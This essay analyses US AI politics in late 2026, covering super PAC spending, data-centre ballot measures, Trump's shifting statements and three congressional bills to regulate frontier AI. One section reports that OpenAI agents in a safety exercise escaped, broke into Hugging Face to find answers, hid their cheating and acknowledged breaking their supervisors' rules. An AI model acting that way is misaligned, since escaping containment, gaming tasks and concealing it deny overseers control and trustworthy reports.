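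The industry's campaign then faltered. Leading the Future reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, $44.4 million of it from groups wanting stricter rules. The populist groups among them opposed eleven candidates, all of whom lost. Most Republicans backed by AI super PACs also lost, according to *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

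This is limited evidence, because Democrats won by wide margins almost everywhere, and many of the Republicans would have lost anyway. In an NBC exit poll that Gage cites, 56 per cent of voters said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote, but voters can consider an issue important and still vote for their usual party. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, judges that AI decided people's votes only in some local races and ballot measures.

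The ballot measures are better evidence because voters decided directly on data centres. Gage counts 41 measures in ten states, and the industry lost 40. Hashim reports that Goldman Sachs warned investors that short moratoria could affect about 45 per cent of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity. If that is right, local voters may slow the construction of AI infrastructure more than anything Congress has done. Axios finds that Sanders and Bannon are also closest on opposing data centres. But people had local reasons to vote this way, such as noise and electricity bills, so a vote against a data centre isn't an endorsement of a ban on superintelligence.

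The coalition's two wings contributed differently to the elections. Gage divides AI politics into six factions and separates the left-leaning "AI populists" from the "MAGA populists." She finds that only three factions, not including the MAGA populists, spent serious money on the elections. The populist right mainly offers access to Republican voters and to Trump.

### Bannon and the president

Trump has gone back and forth on AI. On 14 September 2026 he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. The following week he told the UN General Assembly that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI, and that whoever won the race for superintelligence would win overall, Roll Call reported. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force. In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind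 China, according to Reuters. Later that month he told foreign leaders that the United States opposed robust regulation.

His administration's actions have changed more consistently than his language. At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report on the risks AI poses in cybersecurity, biology and loss of control, and asked a senior official to set up an incident-reporting system. By early December it had given frontier developers until the end of the month to hire outside safety auditors. Hashim and colleagues say that a law requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model would, in effect, formalise what the administration already does.

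Bannon's group had asked Trump for mandatory testing and government approval. This may be the coalition's largest effect on policy so far, but the only evidence is that Bannon asked for something and later got part of it. Bullock dates the change among Trump's officials to April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. Before that, the White House had mostly dismissed national security risks from AI and concentrated on preempting state laws. The Statement on Superintelligence, which Bannon signed, had been public for about six months by then and had not visibly changed the administration's position. Bannon may have made it easier for Trump to change course without upsetting his supporters, but officials alarmed by Mythos had enough reason to change course without him.

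### Three bills, none of them a ban

The three proposals before Congress would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November and have since released a discussion draft. The table follows the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

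| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release of a model | No binding federal safety standards, but the government could block a dangerous model | Needs approval | Must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary could block it |
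| Limits on AI that improves AI | Not addressed directly | Not addressed directly | The regulator could limit the growth of capabilities and require human oversight |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the coalition wants. It would require tests before a company used a model internally or released it, and would make developers liable for unintended harm their models caused others. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body, could limit how fast capabilities grow. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research, and they call the bill the first to address recursive self-improvement directly. The Sanders and Casar bill arguably did so earlier, because it would forbid systems able to automate AI research. The SAFE AI Act would leave the decision to a regulator, which could adjust the limits as evidence came in, instead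 of writing a prohibition into criminal law.

Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect after 18 months, though the commerce secretary would get emergency powers almost immediately. The delay matters a lot if METR is right about how much AI already speeds up Anthropic's research.

Sanders, Bannon and Casar sponsored none of the three. The legislators who wrote them are mostly mainstream Democrats. The one Republican, Maloy, says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Sara Jacobs's office, that companies should show "they've done their homework" before wide release, and she stresses that Utah could keep its own safeguards. This is a conservative argument for regulation, but it comes more from the preemption fight than from fear of superintelligence.

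Any of these bills will need support from more Republicans. The morning after the election, Hashim thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats, four short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could still veto any bill that passed.

A left-right alliance should be most useful in this situation. Lorenz found that diverse support helped mainly when different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, and that it helped bills from the majority party but not the minority. From January 2027, a Democratic AI bill would meet both conditions. But the alliance would help only if its members supported the same bill. According to Grossmann's *Counterproductive interest group polarization* (2025), many interest groups are moving towards coalitions within one party, partly under pressure to follow its line.

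### Mythos, Hugging Face and the insiders

Events probably did more than the coalition to produce these bills. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a safety exercise escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to find answers to an assignment. Axios reports that they tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules. Safety researchers had warned about similar incidents for years, and a legislator could understand this one without believing that superintelligence was near.

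Lieu and Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act within days of the breach, according to The Framework (2026), and their announcement linked the bill to the incident. The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act give similar reasons. Jacobs says AI companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments", and Beyer mentions recent incidents and expert warnings. These statements fit the timing, though politicians don't always give their real reasons.

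The breach can't explain everything, because Obernolte and Trahan had already published their draft in June. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April is a more likely explanation for the draft.

Warnings from inside the industry came next. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September drew wide attention to the risk of extinction. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote an essay on pacing the frontier. Cappelletti writes that by late September Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for greater government oversight. Their calls weakened the usual argument that regulation is an attack on the industry by people who do not understand it. Hashim and colleagues also use the word "pacing" for the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth in capabilities. A shared word is slight evidence of influence, but an essay on pacing could more plausibly have shaped that clause than the Pro-Human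 Assembly could.

Worry about jobs and data centres explains public anger better than the content of these bills. Cappelletti cites a poll in which 53 per cent of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's effect on the environment, up from 41 per cent a year earlier. That gives politicians a reason to act visibly on AI. But the three proposals mainly concern dangerous models, so they would do little for people worried about their electricity bills or office jobs.

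These causes are hard to separate because the coalition used all of them. Sanders used the Hugging Face breach as an argument, and Coxon spoke at the Assembly. The incidents might have faded from the news sooner without a campaign. But Congress would probably have done much less if no model had escaped, even with the coalition in place. The record before April 2026 supports this, since Trump issued his preemption order less than two months after the Statement.

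### Whether demanding a ban helps milder rules

Even if a ban never passes, demanding one might make regulation look moderate. Sociologists call this a radical flank effect, though radicals can also reduce support for moderates. Herbert Haines found that donations to moderate American civil rights organisations grew as more militant groups became prominent in the 1960s. In *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg ran two online experiments with 2,772 people, on animal rights and climate change. Participants who read about a radical group became more supportive of a moderate one in the same movement. Radical tactics, such as destroying property, produced the effect, but radical aims did not. Sanders and Casar have a radical aim but are pursuing it by introducing a bill, so the experiments give little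 reason to expect their proposal to increase support for regulation.

The AI Policy Institute's June poll is more encouraging for the theory, since voters preferred a ban to no regulation but preferred mandatory standards to a ban. If a ban is under serious discussion, a politician can present strict standards as a sensible compromise. Steinhauser did something similar in his response to the Sanders and Casar bill. However, the poll doesn't show that mentioning a ban raised support for standards, because the pollsters didn't ask a comparable group about standards alone.

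Congress became more ambitious after Sanders announced his bill. In June the leading proposal would have suspended state laws. By December none of the three proposals would do so, and one could limit automated research. Casar called for a ban on recursive self-improvement in early November, about two weeks before the SAFE AI Act's sponsors published their outline. But the sponsors had presumably been working on it for more than two weeks, and the Democrats' victory and METR's findings also came in November. The order of events is therefore consistent with a radical flank effect but doesn't prove one.

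There is also some evidence of a backlash. Reason's attack on the Sanders and Casar bill focuses on its broadest provisions, such as criminal penalties for systems already in use, which critics could use to discredit AI regulation in general. Trump's talk of a globalist scheme to control AI serves the same purpose. Obernolte, the Republican co-leader of the original FRONTIER Act, is not formally on the revised version, though Trahan says they are still talking. The loss of preemption would explain his absence at least as well as fear of a ban would.

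The strongest evidence against the backlash theory is that the industry was already fighting moderate rules. The super PACs entered the Bores race before any member of Congress had introduced a ban on superintelligence, and his New York bill would have regulated AI companies without stopping them. The industry probably would not have cooperated even if advocates had not demanded a ban.

Earlier campaigns suggest that the larger danger comes when a coalition must decide whether to compromise. The nuclear freeze movement didn't get a freeze, but it probably helped bring Reagan to negotiations, and its allies in Congress could vote for lesser measures. The cloning coalition refused a narrower ban and got no federal law. Casar's "skinny bill" suggests that he would accept less than he first asked for. But if progressives rejected the SAFE AI Act as too weak while most Republicans rejected it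 as too strong, it could fail as the cloning bans did.
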